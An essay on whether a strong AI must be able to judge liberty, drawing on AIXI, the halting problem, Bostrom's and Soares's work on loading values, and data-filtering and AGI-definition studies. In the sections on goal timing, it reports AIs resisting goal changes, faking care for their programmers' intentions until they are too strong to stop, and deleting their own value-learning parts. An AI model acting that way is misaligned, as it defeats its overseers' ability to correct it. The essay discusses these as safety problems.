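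The joke works because arithmetic has a short rule. The method children learn at school replaces a table of 10^20 sums, one for each pair of numbers with up to ten digits. If liberty also has a short rule, people who propose to teach it through examples are making the same mistake as the characters in the dialogue. But if Yudkowsky is right about the complexity of value, liberty probably has no such rule, and learning a great deal from examples may be the only sensible approach.

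The inequality still applies to a system that learns, as long as the whole includes the data. Let R be the learning rule and D the data, counting any random numbers that the training draws on as part of D. Running R on D produces the trained system, so if that system can judge liberty,

K(A) ≤ K(R) + K(D) + c

where c again covers the instruction that gets A out. R might take a few thousand bits and D many billions. The ability to judge liberty could then be far more complicated than the learning rule, although it is still no more complicated than the rule and the data together. Step 7 compares judging liberty with "solving strong AI". If solving strong AI means finding the learning rule, the comparison could easily come out the other way round.

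### AIXI

AIXI is the extreme case of a short rule that gets everything else from data. It is the ideal agent of which AIXItl, the brute-force design mentioned in the 2014 discussion, is a cut-down version. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation together with a reward, which is just a number. In words, Hutter's formula for choosing the action is:

1. Consider every program that could be generating the agent's surroundings, and keep those that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received so far in response to its actions.
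2. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length), so that every additional bit halves the weight.
3. For each possible action, work out the total reward that would follow up to some fixed future time, averaged over the programs according to their weights. Assume that at every later step the agent will again pick the best action in the light of what it has seen by then.
4. Take the action with the highest average, and repeat the calculation after the next observation.

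The first two steps are a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s. The third is a standard way of planning under uncertainty, which alternates between averaging over what might happen and choosing the best response. The whole formula fits on a line or two.

AIXI's formula mentions no human value. One commenter, arguing against Kruel, wrote that agents of this type have "not one jot or tittle in their equations for peace, freedom, happiness, or love". But an AIXI that could observe human societies might still end up tracking liberty. People who can leave a bad employer behave differently from people who cannot, so a program that took account of this would predict their behavior better. In its first step, AIXI would discard programs that got such predictions wrong. This knowledge would come from the observations rather than the formula.

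The reward also comes from outside. When another commenter asked what puts it into AIXI's input, AIXI's defender answered that a human operator does. The commenter objected that this left some of the hardest parts to somebody else while claiming that intelligence was simple. The objection is fair, at least if we want the machine to do anything in particular. The formula is short partly because it leaves out the operator's judgments about which outcomes deserve a reward.

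Using AIXI to show that strong AI is simple also has a problem, which is that K ignores running time. Kruel argued that efficiency is a crucial part of what we mean by intelligence, since with unlimited computing power one could try every solution. Another critic said that the mathematical software needed to run the formula on real computers would have to be hugely superhuman before the resulting AI was even as clever as a chimpanzee. People had written small approximations of AIXI by then, and a commenter who had implemented one said that on an ordinary laptop it was at the level of winning Pac-Man.

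No computer, however fast, can run AIXI exactly, because it would have to determine whether each candidate program will ever produce its next output. AIXI therefore doesn't prove that a *practical* general AI has a short program. But PhilosophyTutor's step 7 takes for granted that no such program exists, and AIXI shows that this assumption needs an argument.

### The reply from the halting problem

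That last difficulty is a form of the halting problem, which hairyfigment had used differently against PhilosophyTutor. PhilosophyTutor had argued that hairyfigment must believe they could tell a utopia from a superficially attractive dystopia, given enough information, because they used the two terms to mean different things. Some part of hairyfigment's brain must then be able to do this. Hairyfigment called this trivially false, because they could consider the distinction between Turing machines that halt and those that don't meaningful without any part of their brain being able to draw it reliably.

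A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and it halts if its program eventually stops. Every program either stops or doesn't, so the distinction is clear, but it can be easy or very hard to tell which a program will do. A program that sets a counter to one and keeps subtracting two until it reaches zero is an easy case. It will run forever, because the counter is always odd. A very hard case is a short program that checks the even numbers from four upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. In 1742, Christian Goldbach raised the question of whether such a number exists, and for more than 250 years nobody could work out whether that program would stop.

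Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. If such a predictor existed, you could write a second program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, stopping if the prediction is "runs forever" and looping forever if it is "stops". The prediction would be wrong either way, so the predictor cannot exist. PhilosophyTutor thought a Turing machine can probably model a human brain, and if so, brains have the same limitation.

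Hairyfigment's reply therefore succeeds against the argument from meaning. People can understand a distinction without a reliable way to apply it, and this could be true of the distinction between a good society and one that only looks good.

It weakens the eight steps, which PhilosophyTutor posted in response, much less. These refer only to hairyfigment's own ability to judge liberty, mistakes included. Hairyfigment can see that the program with the odd counter never stops, and a simulation of hairyfigment would see it too. The simulation would presumably get stuck on Goldbach's program, as hairyfigment would. No program solves the halting problem, but if a Turing machine can model hairyfigment's brain, then some finite program reproduces all of hairyfigment's *opinions* about which programs halt. Steps 4 and 7 need only a program that does the same for hairyfigment's opinions about liberty.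 In a later comment, PhilosophyTutor wrote that people mostly get by with a somewhat fuzzy "reasonable person" standard.

The comparison between liberty and halting is also imperfect because Turing's proof depends on having no limit on how long a program may run. You can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. A question about whether the inhabitants of some society will be free during the next century also covers a limited time. The halting problem could arise again if one asked whether they will be free *forever* under a constitution that gives all power to a dictator as soon as a certain computer search succeeds, but few arguments about liberty depend on such cases.

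Everyone could agree that a program never stops and still be wrong, because the program might stop tomorrow. It is less clear that everyone could be wrong about liberty. One commenter suggested that liberty might be like pornography, in that people know it when they see it but draw the line in different places, and no formal definition covers everyone's conception. If so, what counts as liberty depends largely on human judgment, and a program that reproduced that judgment would capture most of the concept. Even then, people can misjudge a society because someone has hidden the relevant facts from them.

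Limiting the claim to fallible human judgment protects the eight steps from the halting problem, but a program that copies hairyfigment's judgment also copies hairyfigment's mistakes. A superintelligence that wanted to create confusing cases could run that program as often as it liked to find those mistakes.

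## Whether the simpler problem must be solved first

Even if a program for judging liberty were much shorter than a program for a whole human mind, people might not write it first. A commenter on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* made this objection to PhilosophyTutor's step 8, which calls it unreasonable to imagine a world that has superhuman AI but no solution to the problem of judging liberty. The commenter wrote that people can solve the more complicated of two problems first, "especially if there is more known about it".

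Which problem people solve first also depends on what they are working on. NASA landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, before wheeled suitcases were common. A wheeled suitcase is much simpler than a Saturn V rocket, but the rocket had many engineers, a deadline and a noticeable share of the federal budget, while hardly anyone was trying to improve suitcases.

Judging liberty could easily suffer the same neglect. Armstrong expected that people would probably develop a powerful AI for a military or commercial purpose, and military and commercial customers have little need for a machine that notices when a contented population is unfree. Progress on judging liberty is also harder to measure. One commenter valued AIXI because it reduces the vague problem of intelligence to predicting a sequence, where anyone can measure progress. It is easy to see which of two programs better predicts the same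 file, but their judgments about whether a society is free can't be scored until people agree on the right answers.

Step 8 is still somewhat persuasive as a forecast. PhilosophyTutor thought that building strong AI was many orders of magnitude harder than rigorously defining "liberty". With a gap that large, the definition would usually come first if people put similar effort into both, but they may not.

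PhilosophyTutor's reply avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on effort. If judging liberty is part of strong AI, nobody can finish strong AI without it. The wheeled suitcase could come after the Moon landing because the landing didn't require it, but the rocket's engines had to work by launch day. The reply is also correct, but it shows only that the ability to judge liberty must exist by the time strong AI is finished.

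### Two meanings of "solved"

The objection and the reply can both be true, because "solved" can mean either that a machine can do the task or that people understand how the task is done. These can happen decades apart. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and it relieved headaches long before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works.

Such gaps are common in machine learning. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of recognising cats in a video. Writing a correct rule for this by hand is difficult if not impossible, but engineers can train a system to recognise cats and still be unable to write down the rule.

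If strong AI means a machine with every human ability, a machine must be able to judge liberty to count as strong AI. Its makers may not understand how it does this until later, if ever. For thousands of years, parents have raised children who can recognise a tyrant, without any theory of how the brain does it.

PhilosophyTutor concluded that it makes no sense to imagine a strong AI to which we can't explain liberty. The machine's ability is enough for that, since explaining liberty to a listener who already has the concept may take no more than using the word. Engineers need more than the machine's ability if they want to make liberty part of its goals, or to know in advance which unfamiliar societies it will misjudge.

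### Building a mind without understanding it

Armstrong didn't explain why brute force could produce strong AI but not an AI that respects liberty. A plausible reason is that every search needs a way to test candidates. A computer can automatically check whether a program predicts its observations or wins its games, but the engineers have no program that can check whether another program respects liberty.

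Literal brute force is hopeless in practice. The commenter who had implemented a small approximation of AIXI explained that its planning method considers every available action at least once. Another commenter pointed out that to write a text of 1,000 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, it would have to consider 27^1000 texts, a number with more than 1,400 digits. The first commenter added that the program was bad at connecting observations separated by a lot of noise, but regarded both faults as technical problems that some academic might solve.

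Modern training methods are far more efficient because they use each error to adjust the network. But engineers still write the test and leave the algorithm to find the solution, so Armstrong's point doesn't depend on an absurd amount of computing power. A network can gain any ability that improves its score without its makers understanding that ability, and training doesn't particularly favor learning about liberty unless liberty affects the score.

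Armstrong's other route to powerful AI was to copy a brain without understanding it and let evolution improve the copy. PhilosophyTutor answered that the same technology could copy a philosopher. This is a good reply to the question of which problem must be solved first, because a competent judge of liberty would be available as soon as the technology was. But if the copies were too crude to function as stable people, as Armstrong then supposed, powerful AI could arrive before any copy was sane enough to act as a consultant.

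PhilosophyTutor doubted that even a good copy could evolve into something vastly superhuman, since nothing in physics or biology guarantees that the human brain can be improved that far. Similarly, breeding cheetahs for speed will not produce one that runs at a significant fraction of the speed of light. The doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the simpler problem must be solved first, because strong AI only has to match people, and crude copies could lead to it without evolving very far.

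Selection can also pass a test in ways the test's designers never considered. Soares describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to develop an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. An oscillator is far simpler than a mind, so this doesn't show that evolution could repair a badly copied brain. If the tests for the crude copies were about engineering or trading, their judgment about liberty would survive only if it helped with these tasks or depended on something that did.

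One commenter suggested, much as Kruel did, that an AI built with so little understanding would fail to be powerful. Armstrong replied that nobody needs to worry about the AIs that fail, and that a program designed to optimise the economy might turn out to be motivated to eliminate all humans. He said nothing he had seen had ever lowered his estimate below 20% for the probability that a superintelligent AI would be dangerous. Kruel's reasoning about designed software is also weaker here, because a search keeps whatever works, even if nobody can explain it.

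### What computers mastered first

PhilosophyTutor thought that judging liberty was a comparatively small problem, partly because people do it so easily. The history of AI is a reason to distrust this kind of evidence. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others observed that some tasks adults consider difficult were much easier for computers than things every small child can do. Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

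Chess was the most famous case. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, when no program could reliably tell cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. Programs could not do that until the 2010s, although most three-year-olds can do it and few adults play chess well.

Moravec claimed that perception and movement require enormous computing resources while reasoning requires very little. If he was right, computers mastered the easier problem first, and people had been wrong about which problem was easier. Marvin Minsky emphasised that the hardest human skills to reverse-engineer are those that operate below conscious awareness. For example, we notice the effort of planning a chess move but not the work our brains do when we see the board.

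Some judgments about liberty may be like seeing, which people do easily without knowing how. A visitor to the society that assigns jobs and marriages might feel on the first evening that something was wrong, yet be unable to say why. If so, the ease with which hundreds of millions of people use the word "liberty" is little evidence of how much a machine would need to do the same. Moravec's observation is therefore more of a problem for step 2, the claim that judging liberty takes substantially less than a whole brain, than for step 8. It does not affect the argument from parts, because a machine that plays superb chess but cannot recognise a cat does not have every human ability.

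Abilities later arrived in another surprising order, with language models writing passable essays on John Stuart Mill before robots could be trusted to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. One likely reason is that people have written a vast amount about politics, but detailed records of the forces and movements involved in tidying a kitchen are scarce. The order in which machines acquire abilities depends on what data their makers have, as well as on how complicated the abilities are.

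### When a machine's goals have to be set

The argument from parts implies that AI will be able to judge liberty by the time strong AI is complete, but that may be too late for safety.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the institute where Armstrong worked, explained why in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 20*, a post for an online reading group on the book, quotes his warning that an unintelligent agent "might lack the capability to understand or even represent any humanly meaningful value". But if its makers wait until it is superintelligent, it may be able to resist changes to its motivation. They can't leave it switched off until it understands because, as the post points out, it probably has to run for a while to acquire the necessary concepts, and during that time it acts on whatever goals it already has.

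Bostrom imagined a programmer who has to write the goal in code near the start of this process. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, and he expected similar difficulties with freedom and justice. Defining happiness in other human terms isn't enough, because the programmer must define those terms too, until the definition contains only mathematical operations and locations in the computer's memory.

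The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the same post, disagreed with Bostrom's argument that giving a machine ethics would be extremely hard. Bostrom had based this argument on the complexity of computer vision. Davis replied that vision is itself a central problem of AI, so Bostrom was already assuming that someone would solve it. He considered understanding human ethics one of the easier problems in AI, and a necessary one. He argued that a machine would need this understanding to follow stories and to manipulate people as skilfully as Bostrom feared, because anyone who seems completely amoral is at a great disadvantage in manipulating others.

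This is PhilosophyTutor's argument from parts with a reason for thinking that the part is necessary. Davis is probably right about a superintelligence that can outwit people socially. But his own proposal for making it safe runs into the problem of timing. He suggested choosing a group of admirable dead people and instructing the AI not to do anything that they would mostly have seriously disapproved of. They had to be dead so that the AI couldn't manipulate their preferences. He acknowledged that this would be impossible until an AI with very powerful understanding existed. By then, if Bostrom is right, the AI already has other goals and may not care about the instruction. (Davis also said he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 1700 than with one that considered the question for itself. Many admired people of 1700 had no serious objection to slavery.)

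An AI could resist a change of goal without being hostile. If its goal is to make people smile, it can predict that a different goal would lead to fewer smiles, so preventing the change serves its current goal. In a passage that appears in John Danaher's blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (4)* (2014), Bostrom added that such an AI might find out what its programmers meant so that it could pretend to care about it until it was too strong for them to interfere.

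Bostrom considered a way to avoid the dilemma called motivational scaffolding. Programmers give the AI simple temporary goals, let it learn about the world, and replace those goals once its concepts are good enough to express the intended values. The AI would gain the necessary understanding before it received its lasting goals, but the method works only if the AI permits the replacement.

Soares found the same obstacle in a machine that learns its values gradually. The machine rates possible outcomes and takes whichever action leads to the best one, while labelled examples from its makers adjust the ratings. After some examples, it might still give a high rating to worlds full of animatronic dummies that imitate happy people. It can predict that further examples would lower this rating and lead it to make fewer dummies. Removing the part of itself that learns from examples would prevent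 this, so it has a reason to do so if it can. Later lessons about liberty would then have no effect on its goals. Researchers had begun to look for designs that would rate such self-modification poorly, but Soares wrote in 2015 that no complete proposal existed.

Setting the goal early can also fail when nobody wants to change it. Soares imagined programmers who want a machine to produce diamond. The machine models the world as atoms, so they label examples by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds carbon atoms in the model. The machine later discovers nuclear physics and models the world as protons, neutrons and electrons instead. The tool may now find no carbon atoms. The machine would then be indifferent between all the outcomes it considers likely, and its actions would depend on the tiny probability that carbon atoms are fundamental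 after all.

Something similar could happen with liberty. A machine's early model might describe societies in terms of laws, prohibitions and punishments, and its makers might set it to avoid worlds where dissenters are in prison. It might later learn how to shape people's wishes so that nobody dissents. That would satisfy its goal, which would still refer to prisons, because there would be no dissenters to imprison.

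### Learning from text before learning goals

Bostrom and Soares were writing before large language models. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, including constitutions, novels about tyranny and centuries of argument about freedom. They then train it to follow instructions and behave as they want. A model can therefore learn a good deal about liberty before anyone trains it towards a goal.

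A commenter on Armstrong's post had come close to this idea in 2014. The commenter asked why Armstrong wouldn't have a machine learn the "Idea of the Good" from a large collection of cultural works and then explain what it had learned, if he could trust it to answer loosely worded questions. *Superintelligence 20* mentions a related scheme but warns that it isn't necessarily safe. Someone with a question-answering machine that understood human concepts could ask it which action would best serve any goal they could put into words, and then take that action.

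Training on text weakens the part of Bostrom's dilemma in which an early machine is too unintelligent to represent human values. A model can learn what people mean by "freedom" while it is still far too weak to resist its makers, and no programmer has to define the word in terms of memory locations. Soares worried that a machine learning values from examples might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and ask whether brains matter only after its programmers had lost interest. But he thought a machine with a sufficiently refined model of people might already have the information to work out that they care more about brains than wind. Human writing contains a lot of information for building such a model.

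But Bostrom's problem was how to load values into a machine, and understanding alone doesn't do that. Researchers can find activity inside a network that correlates with a concept, but they can't yet isolate the concept of liberty and make the network pursue it. Developers mostly train networks by rewarding outputs that people or other models rate highly. This could teach a network to protect liberty or to produce whatever gets high ratings, and its behavior would look the same either way in most ordinary cases.

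A model's ability also keeps growing after its developers start to shape its goals. They may train it with reinforcement learning on long, difficult tasks, which can make it more capable and change what it pursues at the same time. If the model becomes able to resist correction before the rewards capture what its developers meant, they will have missed the chance to use its understanding of liberty, even though it had that understanding early enough.

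## Whether general ability can exist without a concept of liberty

The worry about timing depends on a capable machine eventually understanding liberty. The last objection in the 2014 discussion was that it might never understand it. A commenter argued that a copy of any human brain, even a seriously flawed one, would count as strong AI, and that some person, perhaps a psychopath, might have no concept of liberty.

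One such psychopath would be enough to refute the claim that every possible general AI must be able to judge liberty, because a copy of that person would be a general AI that cannot. PhilosophyTutor's suggestion of copying a philosopher would not change this.

A counterexample to the claim that general ability requires a concept of liberty must be a mind that has the ability but lacks the concept. A newborn baby doesn't qualify because it lacks both. Describing an otherwise normal adult with no idea of liberty isn't enough either, because a description can contain a hidden contradiction. For example, we can describe a chess champion who has never learned how knights move, even though no such champion could exist.

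People can keep their general ability despite surprising gaps. Those with prosopagnosia struggle to recognise faces, sometimes even those of their own family. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had this condition and wrote many books. But recognising faces depends heavily on a few patches of the brain, which a stroke can damage while sparing most of the rest. The concept of liberty may not be separable in this way, since it would be very surprising if a stroke took away a patient's grasp of liberty and nothing else.

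### Whether psychopaths lack knowledge or concern

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation, and a lack of guilt and empathy. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair published a study that seemed to show that psychopaths lack some moral knowledge. He tested how well ten psychopaths and ten other offenders distinguished moral transgressions, such as hitting another child, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people, including young children, say that talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it but that hitting would not. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes Blair's finding that patients with a legal classification of psychopathic disorder struggled to make this distinction.

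The psychopaths in Blair's study erred on the strict side, treating breaches of convention as wrong even with permission. Blair suspected that they wanted to show they had learned the rules. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl reported a version of the test in which this strategy would not work. They told 109 prisoners how many of the listed acts were moral wrongs and asked them to pick those acts out. Prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

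Other researchers have used dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. In *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care* (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser found that 14 psychopathic offenders judged such dilemmas much as other people did. However, some studies find that psychopaths are more willing to sacrifice the one person. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* offers a way to reconcile some of these results by proposing that psychopathic traits affect what people would do more than what they consider acceptable. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments.

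*Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment designed to separate knowledge of society's standards from concern for them. The experimenters asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and asked others whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits misunderstood society's standards, the traits should predict both kinds of answer equally well. If they understood the standards but did not share them, the traits should mainly predict the personal answers. The results suggested that both explanations were partly right.

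These dilemmas may also miss the kind of judgment that psychopathy affects most. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling for the victim. In the paper's community samples, psychopathy did affect judgments about causing distress. This could matter for liberty, because tyrants rule largely through fear, and someone who doesn't see much wrong with frightening people may underestimate how much tyranny harms them. Still, most of the evidence suggests that psychopathy involves a lack of concern, with some gaps in knowledge.

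None of these researchers tested the concept of liberty. Blair's task comes closest because it depends on what an authority can permit, but participants don't have to judge whether the pupils are free. Psychopaths are also unlikely to lack the concept. Many of the participants were prisoners, who know what locks, guards and parole boards do, and a manipulative person has to notice who can refuse them and who can't. The commenter said only that a person without the concept might exist. That is still possible, but psychopathy gives little reason to think that such a person does exist.

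### Leaving a subject out of a machine's reading

Researchers can choose the text they train a language model on, whereas they cannot raise a child who never encounters the idea of liberty. Recent experiments have left whole subjects out of the training text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to train models that knew little about biological weapons. They used another model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 papers on related subjects. Their strictest filter discarded every training document that contained at least two of those terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on the rest.

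The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of relevant biology, but they did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of everyday physical reasoning, reading, and 53 academic subjects, including law, history and philosophy. The ignorance was also hard to reverse, even with further training on some 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about the missing subject.

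In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) did something similar with medicine, but removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model took about 7,000 times as much computing power as an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well.

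So a system can be fairly good at many things but ignorant of a field that educated people know something about. But these models were far from general AI. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once a model scored 50% on the public version of their biology test, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on that version. A much more capable machine might work out a missing subject from everything else it knew.

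A machine might also learn the concept of liberty from a good explanation. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. They lacked the facts but could still understand them. A machine that lacked the concept of liberty but could learn it this way would refute the claim that every general AI must already represent liberty, but not PhilosophyTutor's narrower claim that it makes no sense to imagine a strong AI to which we can't explain liberty. Refuting that claim would take a machine that could not understand liberty however patiently people explained it.

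### Why liberty would be harder to remove

Most writing about liberty doesn't use the few famous words for it, whereas medicine has its own journals, exams and thousands of words that rarely appear elsewhere. A filter could delete every page that mentions "freedom" and still leave stories of a teenager arguing about a curfew, an employee who cannot afford to quit, and a woman hiding money from her husband. Anyone who learned from these stories what ordinary verbs such as "let", "force" and "refuse" mean would also learn a good deal about liberty.

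A model can learn something about a subject that rarely appears in its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from occasional French sentences in its English training documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works well for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as toxicity. Liberty doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it is a kind of knowledge but is neither precise nor confined to a few documents.

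To remove the concept of liberty from a model's training data, a developer would have to discard most law, history, fiction and gossip. General ability would probably suffer, because the model would have little left from which to learn how people behave. Someone could test this prediction, and it might be wrong, because Rathi and Radford found that even poor filters can work if developers set them to discard more and spend more on training.

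But a concept can be hard to remove from training data without being necessary. GPT-2 did not need French for anything its developers wanted it to do. If liberty turned out to be equally hard to filter out, the reason might be that people write about it so often, not that intelligence requires it.

### Models that have read only old texts

Some researchers train models only on text written up to a certain date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 7.24 billion parameters on English texts from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of them books, with some parliamentary debates, court records and pamphlets. It answered 43% of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a modern model about half its size. The 1913 model was trained on much less text, and the questions assume modern science and language.

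This model was trained on plenty of material about liberty. The text covers a period that includes the American and French revolutions, the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, and John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Its conversational training also included 15 exchanges from parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864, with the politicians' own words as the model's answers, so it may well reproduce some of their views about who deserved liberty. But the text ends in 1913, before the work of Berlin, Pettit and Orwell and before the totalitarian states of the twentieth century. That makes the model a good test of Yudkowsky's worry that old examples cannot settle new cases. One could describe to it the society that shapes everyone's wishes and see whether the model's response identifies anything wrong with it.

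A series of such models with different cutoff dates would be better still. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918, mentions a family called Ranke-4B with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. Comparing its earliest and latest members might show whether reading about fascism changes how a model judges a contented, controlled population. Experimenters would have to check that no later text had leaked into the training data, since Luo and colleagues note that a model with a cutoff of 1930 could correctly identify the American president in 1936.

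A model from another tradition would be a harder test. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a classical Chinese model trained on pre-modern works. The modern Chinese word for liberty, *ziyou*, is an old expression that originally meant something like doing as one pleases, and it acquired much of its political meaning through nineteenth-century translations of Western works. But Chinese texts expressed the idea long before then. The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic more than 2,000 years old, describes a marsh pheasant that has to walk ten steps for a peck of food and a hundred for a drink, yet doesn't want to be kept in a cage. A reader who understands this passage can begin to understand what is wrong with the comfortable society.

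### Whether predicting people is enough

The best reply to the psychopath objection is that any agent that has to predict, persuade or govern people needs a model of what they resent and resist. This reply doesn't depend on what a machine has read. Davis similarly argued that a skilful manipulator must understand human ethics.

Suppose a machine runs a large company and decides to assign everyone's holidays. Many of the staff would be furious, and some would quit, even though nobody lost pay or days off. A model of people that included only money, health and comfort would not predict this. In the 1960s the psychologist Jack Brehm used the term "reactance" for people's urge to win back a freedom that someone has taken from them. A machine that kept failing to anticipate reactance would manage people poorly and do even worse at diplomacy or conquest.

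This is a strong reason to expect the machine to track something related to liberty, but resistance and unfreedom are different. Slave owners in the American South fought a war rather than give up their slaves, so people sometimes resist most fiercely when *others* are about to become free. A successful tyranny may meet hardly any resistance. In 1985, a model that contained nothing about liberty could have predicted very accurately that a given East German would go to work the next day and keep away from the border. The same model would have failed on the night of 9 November 1989, when the Berlin Wall opened and huge crowds went through.

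To predict that night, a model would have to know what people would do if the guards stood aside. A government that wants to survive also has strong reason to know this. A forecaster needs to know more about what is stopping people when the forecast has to hold across a wider range of circumstances, and that knowledge is most of what is needed to judge non-interference.

The society that shapes its citizens' wishes is a harder case. Everyone would stay if its borders opened, so even an excellent forecast of their behaviour would not reveal a problem. But to shape wishes well, the machine that rules this society needs information about which wishes it produced and what people would have wanted otherwise. It also needs to detect whether anyone can still stop it. This is much of the information needed to judge self-direction and non-domination. The machine might therefore have more information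 about the society's lack of freedom than any visitor, even if it classified that information as "influence" and "threats to the plan" rather than as facts about liberty.

This may not amount to a concept of liberty. The machine has the information but perhaps uses it only to stay in control, which doesn't require working out how free the citizens are. Yudkowsky made a similar point about morality in an exchange with the AI researcher Shane Legg. He argued that a manipulative machine would naturally form a category of things that win human approval, including bribes and lies, but would have no reason to work out what people would approve of if they knew the truth. He accepted, however, that it might be only a short step from a good predictive model of people to what we mean by morality, and that programmers might be able to take it.

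The same is probably true of liberty. A machine that predicts people well in many circumstances has most of what it needs to judge which of two societies is freer. If it also understands language, a person may be able to get that judgment just by asking, provided it answers honestly.

This reply works only for machines that deal with people. Engineers could build a machine that proves theorems and designs alloys without giving it any facts about human beings. It might do brilliant work without a concept of liberty, but it would be a counterexample only if we call it general.

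### How the answer depends on the definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test draws on a leading psychological theory of human abilities and covers ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and general knowledge, each worth 10%. A system must score 100% to count as AGI. The paper estimates that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

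A machine that knew only mathematics and metallurgy would fail the test, because general knowledge includes understanding "human behavior, societies, and institutions". The sample questions cover the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the goals of the American civil rights movement. Another is about whether a shopper named Mary knows that the crisps she has picked up are mouldy, which she doesn't. It is hard to see how a machine could master all of this and be unable to tell which of two societies is freer. A well-educated psychopath would also pass, though, because the test measures understanding of what Mary knows, not concern for her.

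Some of the questions touch on liberty without testing whether the machine has the concept. To measure reading speed, the paper suggests having the machine read a passage and define "feelies". In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, feelies are films that the audience can feel, one of the pleasures that keep a tightly controlled population content. A machine could quickly give the right definition without recognizing that the people watching the films are not free.

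The argument that general ability requires a concept of liberty depends largely on requiring a perfect score. Social science, history and the ability to work out what others are thinking are worth 2% each, so a system that failed all three could still score 94%. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) similarly doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a total can hide such failures, and recommend reporting the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) defends their approach because the theory fixes the areas in advance, so a system cannot pass by excelling at a favourable selection. That is true if the threshold is 100%, but if people start to call systems "AGI" at 90%, such a system may have no grasp of liberty.

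Definitions based on work lead to a different result. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because the charter says "most" and not "all", a system could be very bad at judging constitutional cases and inspecting prisons and still qualify through programming, accounting and logistics. It would struggle to qualify without dealing with people, because so many jobs involve managing, teaching, selling or caring, but these jobs mainly require it to predict what customers and colleagues will tolerate.

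Requiring a system to do *every* job would set a higher standard than *A Definition of AGI* does. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. To reach 100%, machines would have to decide asylum claims. An asylum official must judge how much danger a person would face in a particular country, often from incomplete evidence and against the assurances of that country's government. Making that judgement is much closer to recognising a society that hides its lack of freedom than answering an exam question about the Guardian Council is.

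OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered treating a system as AGI if it can generate $100 billion in profit. A system could meet that standard without understanding liberty or anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone also earns billions but is not generally intelligent.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no definition of AGI is neutral, because calling something intelligent partly means approving of what it can do. If so, whether general AI must grasp liberty depends partly on how much people care that it does. Someone who thinks understanding human affairs requires understanding freedom will choose a definition that makes PhilosophyTutor right. The definition matters less for a forecast. However they define AGI, developers who want machines that can do most paid work will probably keep training them on human writing, which discusses liberty.

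## Defining and measuring liberty

A model trained on centuries of argument about liberty has many examples but no definition. In the comments under *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, PhilosophyTutor was challenged to "define liberty in code". Such a definition would determine how free a society's people are from a description of that society, using steps anyone could check. A classifier would instead learn the distinction from societies that people had labelled free or unfree, so nobody would have to say what the free ones have in common.

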